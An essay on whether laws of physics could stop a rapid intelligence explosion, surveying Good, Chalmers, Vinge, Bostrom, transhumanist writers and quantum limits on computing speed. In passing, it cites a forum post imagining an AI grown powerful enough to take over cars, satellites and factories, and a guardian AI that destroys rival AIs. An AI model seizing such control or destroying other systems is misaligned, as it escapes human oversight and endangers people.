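# Physical limits as a barrier to rapid increases in machine intelligence

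## What would it take for a physical limit to block rapid progress?

The laws of physics limit what any computer can do. No signal travels faster than light, a machine that erases information must give off heat, and matter of a given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of data. Mathematics adds further limits, since some problems have no general method of solution on any machine. These limits matter to an old forecast about artificial intelligence (AI), which holds that machines will one day match human intelligence and then far surpass it within years or a few decades. Few people who take the forecast seriously expect machine intelligence to rise forever, but it is unclear how far above human ability it would stop and how soon machines would reach that point.

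### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the forecast its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the date. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip people, and to a version of the argument that Good published in 1959.

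An intelligence explosion would depend on a feedback loop in which people build an AI system, the system helps them build a better one, and the better one helps more. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found that the argument for an explosion rests mainly on a "proportionality thesis": a gain in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. If the gains shrink instead, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

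The second outcome doesn't require a physical limit, because the self-improvement loop can simply be too weak. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, similarly warns that systems may get better at improving themselves for a few generations without any sustained acceleration. So a rise that fizzles out is not, by itself, evidence of a physical limit.

### Terms and units

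Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is now usually called a superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined one as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition leaves open what the intellect consists of, but it excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can do but are not intellects. Bostrom observed that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

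"Singularity" is used less consistently. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word, and in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our existing models of the future stop working. Chalmers found that some people mean only technological change too rapid to predict, while others use a strict sense borrowed from mathematics, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time. Chalmers himself uses the word for an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

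Known physics rules out an explosion in the strict sense of growth without limit because, as Chalmers points out, energy is finite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives formal upper bounds on self-improvement from limits on energy and communication. But a proof that growth must end somewhere does not rule out Good's intelligence explosion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving", and refuting the second claim does not refute the first.

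Researchers measure the computation that goes into an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. In July 2026, the research institute Epoch AI listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

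Raw FLOP counts don't include improvements in software. A new training method that reaches the same result with half the computation helps a laboratory as much as doubling its stock of chips. Effective compute takes these improvements into account. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the computation used multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with a method twice as efficient as the old one counts as 2 × 10²⁶.

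### Fundamental limits and practical constraints

Fundamental limits, which follow from laws of physics or theorems about computation, are easy to confuse with practical constraints. No engineering can get past a fundamental limit, but further work may loosen a constraint that comes from the technology, energy, materials or money available at the time.

A physical limit can seem to rule out an advance that it actually permits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives an example from chip manufacture. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the Abbe diffraction limit gives the smallest spot that light of a given wavelength can form. For lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and the best modern optics, that is about 69 nanometres, so transistors with 65-nanometre features seemed out of reach. The diffraction limit still holds, but manufacturers went on to use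 the same lasers for several generations of chips at 45 nanometres and below, partly by altering the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right.

A limit can also be real but too distant to matter, which Markov calls a loose limit. Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, must end some day. Two calculations from basic physics put the end 150 and 600 years away, while the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which accounted for technology and cost, put it 10 to 20 years away. The physical limits were therefore too distant to matter to anyone planning a chip factory. For forecasts about superintelligence, the question is likewise whether a limit is close enough to human intelligence to matter.

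### Level, speed and resources

One kind of limit is a ceiling, a level of capability that the process of improvement cannot exceed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible ceilings. The highest applies to intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favor its opponent, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. Other ceilings may be much lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its computation inefficiently. An intelligence explosion that stalls at one of these lower ceilings has met a practical constraint, which a change of technology might remove.

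A physical limit can restrict how fast AI improves without restricting how capable it eventually becomes. Each round of improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, takes time because engineers have to train models and build factories. If no amount of cleverness can reduce that time below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, and the percentage growth rate can keep rising only if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Even with such a minimum, which Ord thinks is likely, growth could still be very fast.

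The remaining possibility is a cap on the total matter, energy or computation available. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Bostrom pointed out that settlers who travel no faster than light can expand their resources only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed, and a quantity that keeps doubling will eventually exceed that. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models physical computing capacity as a limit on which capabilities developers can deploy, separate from the strength of the feedback loop. A laboratory might know how to make a much better system but lack the machines to run it. A shortage of computation may also slow each round of development, so the two are not completely separate.

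A limit on resources becomes a limit on capability only when designers can get nothing more out of each unit of resource. Until then, better software can keep raising capability on the same hardware.

### The height of the ceiling

If a physical limit capped effective compute at a million times its present level, effective compute could still double about twenty times (2^20 = 1,048,576), compared with once if the cap were twice the present level.

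How long would those doublings take? According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months. That is a conservative pace for effective compute because it excludes gains in software. The last column below adds a mild feedback effect, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the present | Doublings available (about) | Time at a steady pace | Time with mild feedback |
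|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 8.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 17.3 years | 4.3 years |

If the ceiling is twice the starting level, the whole explosion amounts to what a laboratory could get by doubling its number of chips. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth can run for years, and for most of that time the ceiling makes almost no difference. In the usual S-shaped curve of growth towards a limit, the growth rate falls to half its unhindered value when the quantity reaches half the limit. This happens around the nineteenth doubling if the ceiling is a million times the starting level, but on the first day if it is only twice that level.

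The arithmetic concerns computation, and it is less certain how computation translates into intelligence. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the same progress can look explosive on one scale and slow on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose standard ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. He also finds it unclear whether even unlimited effective compute would make present kinds of AI system good at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly. Twenty doublings of effective compute might therefore increase intelligence less than one would expect. If so, that is a reason to doubt the explosion, though it has little to do with physics.

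### When a limit would be a barrier

Chalmers allows decades for AI to go from human level to superintelligence, and calls this conservative. A physical limit would prevent a rise that rapid only if it applied to every route to machine intelligence, took effect near the human level, and did so before the rise had happened.

The condition about routes is hard to meet. Vinge named four ways to superhuman intelligence: computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, so a single obstacle might block all three, but the biological route would stay open. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, distinguish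 three ways to advance AI itself, which are better software, better chips and more chips. If chip designs could no longer improve, software still could, and factories could still make more chips. Chalmers's version of the argument needs only one "extendible" method, meaning one that people can readily improve after it has produced a human-level machine, so a limit would have to block every such method to defeat the argument.

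The brain shows that physics permits at least human-level intelligence, so a barrier would have to lie just above that level. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to any limit set by physics or computation, and says it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached one. He also considers the possibility that much higher intelligence can exist but that our ability to create it ends at exactly our own level. He finds this implausible too, though he does not claim to refute it.

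To block rapid progress, a physical limit would have to restrict the speed of thought as well as its quality, because machines that think no better than people might still think much faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it could match minds that think better than ours, since a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight. But human minds, unlike dogs' minds, already do science and design computers. Chalmers expects that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

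A fundamental limit that machines will reach in two centuries cannot stop a rise that takes twenty years. Practical constraints, such as a shortage of electricity, can delay the rise much sooner. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, power, cooling and construction may hold back deployment well before fundamental limits become relevant. If the delay lasted several decades, the forecast of a rapid rise would be wrong, even if such a rise were physically possible.

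### Known and undiscovered limits

For a limit that physicists already know, checking the three conditions is largely a matter of calculation. One works out the bound and estimates whether brains and present computers fall short of it by a factor of two or a factor of a million. People can disagree about the size of the gap even when they know exactly which quantity they are estimating.

An undiscovered limit can't be quantified, so the argument has to be about how likely one is. There is some reason to expect surprises, because the physics of computation is a young subject. Rolf Landauer published his result on the heat cost of erasing information only in 1961, and experimenters confirmed it in 2012. Markov suggests that persistent trouble in engineering a new technology may point to "yet-unknown limits", and he offers the surprising difficulty of building large, reliable quantum computers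 as a possible example. A history of unexplained failures would be better evidence for an undiscovered limit than the mere possibility that one exists.

New physics could equally well help progress. Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that exponential growth in computing power must end "unless new physics is forthcoming", and Markov notes that discovering new particles might offer ways around some present limits. An undiscovered law that blocked rapid progress would also have to be oddly selective, permitting the human brain but forbidding any machine, whatever its material or design, from doing the same work somewhat better or a thousand times faster.

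## How did early transhumanists treat such a limit, and why not as a catastrophe?

The people who argued hardest about the forecast in the 1990s were transhumanists, who want human beings to use technology to move beyond their present bodies and minds. Many of them hoped to see superintelligence in their own lifetimes, but they seldom worried much that a law of nature might forbid it. When they discussed what might prevent it, they usually named a war or software that nobody could write. They mostly treated a physical limit as an unforeseen circumstance, an obstacle that might turn up one day and would disappoint people but not kill them.

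### An end of progress

In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, but he also tried to imagine the symptoms people would see if it was never going to come. He started from a disagreement about hardware at an August 1992 workshop, held by the computer company Thinking Machines, on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. A few others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

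Vinge wrote that the Singularity might never happen if neurons are that powerful, or if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle had a sound argument against machine minds. The sign would be hardware performance curves that began to level off in the early 2000s.

He blamed the levelling off on design work rather than physics. Each generation of hardware is more complicated than the last, so engineers need more automated help to design it. If machines can't take over more of the thinking, the designs eventually become too complex for engineers to manage, and progress levels off. The feedback loop that was supposed to produce an intelligence explosion would then be too weak to sustain even the progress people were used to.

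Vinge described the world that would result as rather pleasant. It would have very powerful hardware, and digital signal processing good enough to pass for analogue, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see it as a golden age, and "it would also be an end of progress". He compared it to the future Gunther Stent had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Vinge was much more afraid of the Singularity happening than of it not happening, and his essay mentions human extinction as something that might follow from it.

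### Limits built into the definition

The Extropians, a transhumanist group, shared their name with the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. Their list of principles began with boundless expansion. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, nevertheless included physical limits in its definition of the Singularity. Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey, who signed that definition, started from a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture feeds more people, more people means more brains at work, and the next technology arrives sooner. They expected growth to slow as technology approached fundamental limits such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Progress that speeds up and later slows down must be fastest at some moment in between, and they called that moment the Singularity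 because it happens only once in human history.

A physical limit can't prevent a Singularity defined as the moment of fastest progress, since without a limit progress might keep accelerating and never reach such a moment. The limit only affects when the Singularity comes, and a higher limit makes it later.

The surviving copy of these answers is on the website of Robert Munafo, who adapted several of them and last updated the page in January 2011. Only Eder and McCluskey signed the definition, but Munafo's initials also appear under the next answer, on when the Singularity will occur, which combines material from different periods. It puts the gap between the brain and computers "in 1998" at a factor of about 50,000, which a doubling every two years would close in about 32 years. But it also mentions that processor clock speeds levelled off at about 5 gigahertz and that manufacturers got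 round this by using several processors at once. That remark must have been written after 1998, because the same answer gives 300 megahertz as the speed of a typical chip that year. The expectation of a slowdown near the limits of physics therefore seems to be older, and the remark about clock speeds is hindsight.

In the first version of his paper on the arrival of superintelligence, Bostrom (1997) cited the Bekenstein bound as one reason why computing power can't grow exponentially forever. The bound caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. But he thought Moore's law would lose its credibility long before computers came near any absolute limit, and he trusted it only until about 2012. He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007. This did not trouble him much, because manufacturers were already working on x-rays, electron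 beams, stacked layers and new materials.

The absolute limits mattered little to Bostrom's case, as his dates show. He put the computing power of the human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. If Moore's law held, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. His forecast was weaker for the later dates, which lay beyond the point at which he stopped trusting the trend, but this weakness concerned engineering and money. He noted that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development, and that funding on this scale could not keep growing indefinitely.

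Computer speeds kept up with the lower estimate. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. He wrote that the timing was very uncertain and that he knew of no major breakthrough in general AI, but he gave no physical reason for his estimate.

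### A halt at the human level

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea from about a dozen people, most of them transhumanists or science-fiction writers, and Vinge replied to them. The commenters mostly doubted that change would be so sudden or that the world afterwards would be so impossible to understand. The novelist David Brin saw three ways forward for civilization: some form of Singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society. He did not list a civilization running into a physical limit.

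Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, pointed out that a "resistive term", the equivalent of friction in an equation, can stop any singularity from being singular, and that even superhuman minds would have to obey the laws of the universe. Vinge's reply clearly expresses the transhumanist attitude. He allowed that there might be problems nobody had guessed, but said that some barriers people regard as immutable might also turn out to be misconceptions.

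The physicist Michael Nielsen used physical limits to dispute Vinge's claim that people cannot predict anything about the world after superintelligence. He answered that physics rules some things out for any mind, however clever. He also gave an example of a limit that nobody had expected. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, and the proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Even a complete theory of physics may therefore imply limits that nobody has worked out yet, which makes it harder to dismiss an undiscovered barrier to machine intelligence. The example doesn't make such a barrier likely, because the copying theorem forbids one specific operation and computers can still do almost everything else.

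Max More raised the objection most relevant to a barrier near the human level. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that "drastically superintelligent thinkers" would follow at once. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A machine that thinks faster than one person is not obviously better than a large team of people, and it would still have to wait for the results of experiments. More thought that large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, because the research is difficult and economies are sluggish.

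In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most fervent advocate of the Singularity in the discussion, called this the best objection anyone had raised and tried to work out when it would be correct. In his model, power is the amount of computation an AI has, efficiency is how much intelligence its software gets out of that power, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent AI can rewrite its software to be more efficient, which raises its intelligence again. The process runs away if the gains keep up, and otherwise the AI stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. Chalmers published a similar idea, the proportionality thesis, twelve years later.

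Yudkowsky granted that the stall might come "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that evolution ran into a universal bottleneck. He wrote that, if someone had to guess where AIs would stop, the level where every other intelligent being has stopped would be a reasonable guess.

He nevertheless thought it unlikely. Genes and processes in the developing nervous system wire the human brain, and they are far less intelligent than a person. Humans have never been able to redesign their own neurons, so their similar levels of intelligence are weak evidence about a program that can rewrite itself. He also expected an AI with human-level reasoning to be much more capable than a human, because it would still have the speed and accuracy of ordinary software. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the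 chess computer Deep Blue, able to wonder about a move and check a million positions in a fraction of a second.

Yudkowsky's third answer depends on physics, although he didn't present it that way. If an AI got stuck at the human level because it had run out of computing power, he expected Moore's law to supply more and the AI to break through within ten years at most. But if a physical limit stopped hardware from improving, the AI would have to escape through better software alone, which by assumption it had already failed to do. Such a limit could therefore make a temporary halt permanent, but only if the limit and the software bottleneck fell at about the same point.

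Yudkowsky considered absolute limits to intelligence and wrote that he saw no arguments for them. In a list of possible reasons why humans might remain unaffected by superintelligence, he rated a bottleneck "slightly plausible" and a basic upper limit "not plausible". His argument against the upper limit is rather weak. It is essentially that he and others could think of dozens of interesting things to do with large amounts of computing power, which does not prove that more power brings a higher kind of intelligence. The point about brain wiring is much stronger, but it only removes a reason to expect a limit at the human level.

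The same list includes the only hard physical barrier in this literature, which comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the novel, superhuman thought is physically possible only in the outer parts of the galaxy. Yudkowsky described this as an ad hoc way of getting humans and godlike intelligences into the same story. Vinge said something similar about his stories set in the "Slow Zone", the region where such minds are impossible. Technical progress there levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". The barrier is useful to a novelist because it gives human characters a role in the story.

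### Saturation and collapse

When Vinge discussed the real world in 1998, the barrier he found most likely was one he half-jokingly called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which holds that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Vinge (2005) repeated it to programmers in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. Under this rule, each doubling of hardware effectiveness adds the same amount to what software can do, so a thousandfold improvement adds about ten such steps and a millionfold improvement about twenty. Exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software. Vinge offered the rule as an explanation that analysts might give in 2050 if nothing dramatic had happened. He didn't claim that it was true or say how to measure effectiveness. In September 1998 he rated a failure to manage complexity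 as the second most likely future, behind a very fast Singularity.

Vinge also suggested how to tell which outcome was more likely. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept designing large systems step by step, as engineers design bridges, and on the Singularity if they turned to biological methods and accepted systems whose behavior they couldn't fully predict. By 2005 his examples of biological methods included neural networks and programming as a kind of training or teaching. Developers have since built their most capable AI systems this way, which by Vinge's test counts against Murphy's Counterpoint.

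He also came closest to separating a limit from a catastrophe in the 2005 talk. He told the programmers that exponential growth in hardware can collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce a Singularity. He imagined the collapse as a failure of semiconductors, which almost every machine now depends on and which an electromagnetic pulse could destroy all at once. Growth would level off because hardware designers ran out of inventiveness or because programmers couldn't manage complexity above a certain level. He called that future "Legacy Software Forever" and imagined programmers spending their time digging through old code.

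Vinge suggested two precautions against the collapse. He said people should talk more openly about the known threats, and society should encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, since their skills might save civilization. He offered no precautions against the levelling off, only symptoms to watch for, such as bloated programs and enormous failed projects.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, worked out the second future in more detail, though he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. In this scenario, nobody ever learns to write the necessary software. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers lose interest in faster machines that they cannot use, so manufacturers slow down their improvements. Research into new materials then stagnates, partly because the researchers don't get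 the better computers they need. Moore's law eventually fails, even though "physical barriers to further improvement may not be evident". Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, also gave the main cause as software that keeps falling behind hardware.

This chain of events would be hard to tell apart from a physical limit using only a graph of chip performance, because the curve flattens in both cases. They differ in what could restart growth, since a good idea about software might end the Age of Failed Dreams at any time.

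By 2007 Vinge was less optimistic about a world without a Singularity than he had been in 1993. He sketched three long-term futures for such a world. The first was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, ending in a sudden nuclear war. The second was a golden age, with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone. The third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, was the "Wheel of Time", in which civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. He warned that humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse without a Singularity, since the threats from war and environmental damage would remain. His main recommendation was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

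In 2010, a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, distinguished limits from catastrophes more clearly. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* lists three ways a very fast intelligence explosion, which the site calls "FOOM", might fail to happen within a century or so. In a "human fail", people destroy themselves before anyone builds a suitable AI. In a "hardware fail", physics prevents even the most advanced intelligence from improving much on the supercomputers of about 2020. In a "software fail", there is no better program to write. The contributor asked readers what a small group of people could do to prevent a human fail, but did not ask this about the other two.

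The post is also one of the few texts from this circle that discuss how high a hardware limit would be. In its example, which uses invented numbers, supercomputers run at 10²⁰ operations per second, and working out what humanity as a whole would really want takes 10³⁶. A limit at 10²⁵ would make that project impossible but would still let an AI grow 100,000 times more powerful, perhaps enough to take over cars, satellites and factories. The post's only outside evidence for a hardware fail is Bostrom's estimate of less than 50 percent by 2033, but that figure covers every possible cause of delay.

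### When a missing Singularity meant disaster

A few texts did connect the absence of a Singularity with catastrophe. "Singularitarians" were transhumanists who worked to bring the Singularity about as quickly and safely as possible. Worley reported in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* that they all expected it by about 2030. Most agreed that if it had not happened by then, an existential disaster had probably prevented it permanently or for a very long time. The FAQ is undated, but its earliest forecasts for a sudden Singularity begin in 2005.

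This answer doesn't include a physical limit, perhaps because of how Worley defined the Singularity. In that definition, an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, designs the next one in half the time, and so on until progress is infinitely fast. Unlike Eder's and McCluskey's definitions, which depend on limits, Worley's includes none. Given such a definition and a firm date, almost the only thing that could stop the process is the death or ruin of the people who would start it.

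The explanation is also easy to test, because anyone still waiting for the Singularity in 2030 will know whether a disaster has happened. If none has, the delay must have another cause, such as the difficulty of writing the software, a physical limit or a bad guess about the date. Worley partly admitted this in the next paragraph. He wrote that by 2040 it should be possible to find a suitable AI by brute force, trying one program after another, in case humans were not clever enough to write it themselves.

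Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) included "technological arrest" among the existential risks. It defined an existential risk as anything that would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Under this definition, a civilization that lives on comfortably but never advances further can count as a disaster. The golden age that Vinge described in 1993 would qualify if it lasted forever.

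In later work, Bostrom distinguished a halt in technological progress from destruction. Effective Altruism Concepts' *kinds of possible futures* summarizes a 2009 scheme of his that divides futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau beyond which no further technological advance is feasible, and a "posthuman" future. The scheme lets someone estimate how likely a plateau is without first deciding how bad it would be.

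### How the two affect a forecast

Most of these writers implicitly distinguished physical limits from catastrophes. A physical limit applies to everyone, harms no one directly, and can't be averted, whereas a catastrophe depends on events that might have gone otherwise and can often be prevented. The two affect a forecast differently, regardless of which is worse.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 10 percent chance to some physical limit blocking superintelligence, and a 0.5 percent chance each year to a catastrophe that ends the work for good. These numbers are invented. The limit either exists or doesn't, so the 10 percent is the same whether superintelligence would otherwise take ten years or fifty. The risk of catastrophe grows with time, reaching 1 − 0.995ⁿ after *n* years.

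| Years the work would take | Chance that a limit blocks it | Chance of a catastrophe first | Chance of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 86% |
| 25 | 10% | 12% | 79% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% | 70% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 55% |

The limit is a bigger worry than a catastrophe only for projects shorter than about 21 years, so a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon has more reason to study physical limits than one who expects it in a century. People can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, whereas they can only find out whether the limit exists. Halving the yearly risk of catastrophe raises the chance of success over fifty years from 70 to 79 percent.

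Evidence can change the 10 percent estimate, though the passage of time alone does not. Suppose the limit, if it exists, is equally likely to appear at any of the next twenty doublings of computing power. After ten doublings with no sign of it, the forecaster should lower the estimate to about 5 percent. By contrast, if the yearly risk of a catastrophe really is 0.5 percent, ten years without one do not lower the risk in the eleventh.

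The claim that a limit harms nobody is harder to defend. It is true if one compares the world after the limit with the world today. But Worley expected the Singularity to save millions of lives, and many Extropians had arranged for companies to freeze their bodies in the hope that future technology would revive them. Compared with the future they hoped for, a limit would leave a great many people dead who would otherwise have been saved or revived.

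Whether a limit is a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense depends on why progress stops. If humanity could have built superintelligence but never does, because the software is too difficult or people give up, it has lost something within its reach. If the laws of physics forbid superintelligence, that potential never existed, and humanity has only discovered that it was wrong about its prospects. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams belongs with the first case. It looks like a limit to the people living through it, but better ideas could end it, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a fact of nature and stop trying.

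A physical limit could still make catastrophes more likely or harder to undo. For example, the LessWrong post discusses building a guardian AI that would destroy any other AI that grew too powerful, and that people could later replace with something better. If the guardian were close to the highest level that physics allows, nothing stronger could ever remove it, and a mistake in its design would be permanent.

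In 2007, Vinge worried that if superintelligence is impossible, humans will have to manage their weapons and environment on their own indefinitely. At a 0.5 percent annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for 500 years is only about 8 percent. Superintelligence would improve those odds only if it was safe, and in 1993 Vinge had doubted that people could control it.

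## What does known physics forbid a computer to do?

Few of the transhumanists who mentioned physical limits worked out how high they were. Physicists have calculated four that apply to every computer. They concern its speed, its memory, the delay in signals between its parts and the heat it gives off.

### Energy and speed

A computer works by passing through a series of distinct states, as when a bit changes from 0 to 1. In quantum mechanics, two states are fully distinct, or "orthogonal", if a measurement can always tell them apart. The minimum time needed to get from one to the other depends on the system's energy.

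In 1998, Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a fully distinct state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of components with definite energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system reaches a fully distinct state when the components have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. Low-energy components drift slowly, so a system with little energy can't get there quickly. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

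S(t) = Σ |cₙ|² e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where |cₙ|² is the share of component n and Eₙ is its energy. The two states are fully distinct when S(t) is zero. For any x that is not negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and adding up the results gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so t must be at least h/4E. Some systems reach this bound exactly. For example, an equal superposition of states with energies zero and 2E flips to a distinct state in h/4E seconds and flips back in the same time.

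Earlier versions of the bound limited how fast a system can change by the spread of its energy. A system with a modest average energy can have an arbitrarily large spread, so those versions allowed it to change arbitrarily fast. The new theorem rules this out by using the average energy instead.

Two years later, Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* used the theorem to work out what an "ultimate laptop" could do, an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all that energy went into computing, the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors wouldn't raise the total, since each would get a smaller share of the energy and run more slowly.

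Hans Bremermann had published a similar limit in 1962. He combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle and arrived at c²/h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. This is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure, but with limits this high, a factor of four makes no difference to forecasts about machine intelligence. Part of the gap comes from what one counts. Margolus and Levitin showed that only a system flipping back and forth between two states can reach the top rate. A system that runs through a long series of new states reaches half that rate, about 3 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule. On that count the laptop reaches 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second, twice Bremermann's figure.

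Real computers run far below these rates. Nearly all the energy of an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles and does no computing. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that conventional chips also use the rest inefficiently, because each logic gate moves millions of electrons. Quantum computers reach the bound if one counts only the small amount of energy in the interactions that operate their gates.

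A computer made from ordinary matter has a lower maximum speed. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Anders Sandberg noted that switching a molecule more than about 10¹⁵ times per second takes more energy than its chemical bonds can withstand, so the machine would begin to break up. Lloyd used the same rate in his estimate for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and changed 10¹⁵ times per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

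It is not obvious that the theorem limits computation. Sandberg quotes Rolf Landauer, who thought it too easy to scribble a relation between energy and time on a napkin and pass it off as a law of computing: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." The theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinct state, and to derive a limit on computing from it, one has to assume that every step of a computation needs a new distinct state.

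Stephen Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this assumption is false. He started from a design by Richard Feynman and Alexei Kitaev, in which a quantum computer has a clock register that records how many steps it has completed. In Jordan's machine, the clock starts as a broad wave spread over about as many steps as the whole computation has, rather than at a single step. The wave then travels along the register, and the computation advances with it. Because the wave is so broad, moving it forward by one step hardly changes the machine's state. The machine passes through only about three fully distinct states, whether it carries out a thousand operations or a billion.

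A wave this broad would normally include some completed steps at the start of the computation and some unfinished steps at the end. Jordan avoided this by adding dummy steps, in which nothing happens, at both ends. In one worked example, each end has twice as many dummy steps as there are real steps, and the probability that the machine has finished the computation when someone reads the result is at least 88 percent.

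In this design, the ratio of computing speed to energy grows in proportion to the number of steps, without limit. The whole computation takes about as long as the minimum time for flipping a single bit. Sinitsyn (2017) reached a related conclusion in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*. A single quantum bit can solve certain problems faster than the supposed limit by using states that are not fully distinct. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run.

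Jordan did not conclude that computers can be infinitely fast. If the forces between the machine's parts have a fixed strength, its speed stays limited, though it needs less and less energy to run at that speed. He also left open whether such a delicate machine could withstand noise. He showed that a speed limit returns if one assumes a maximum density of components and a maximum signal speed, because an operation on two neighbouring components can't finish before a signal crosses the gap between them.

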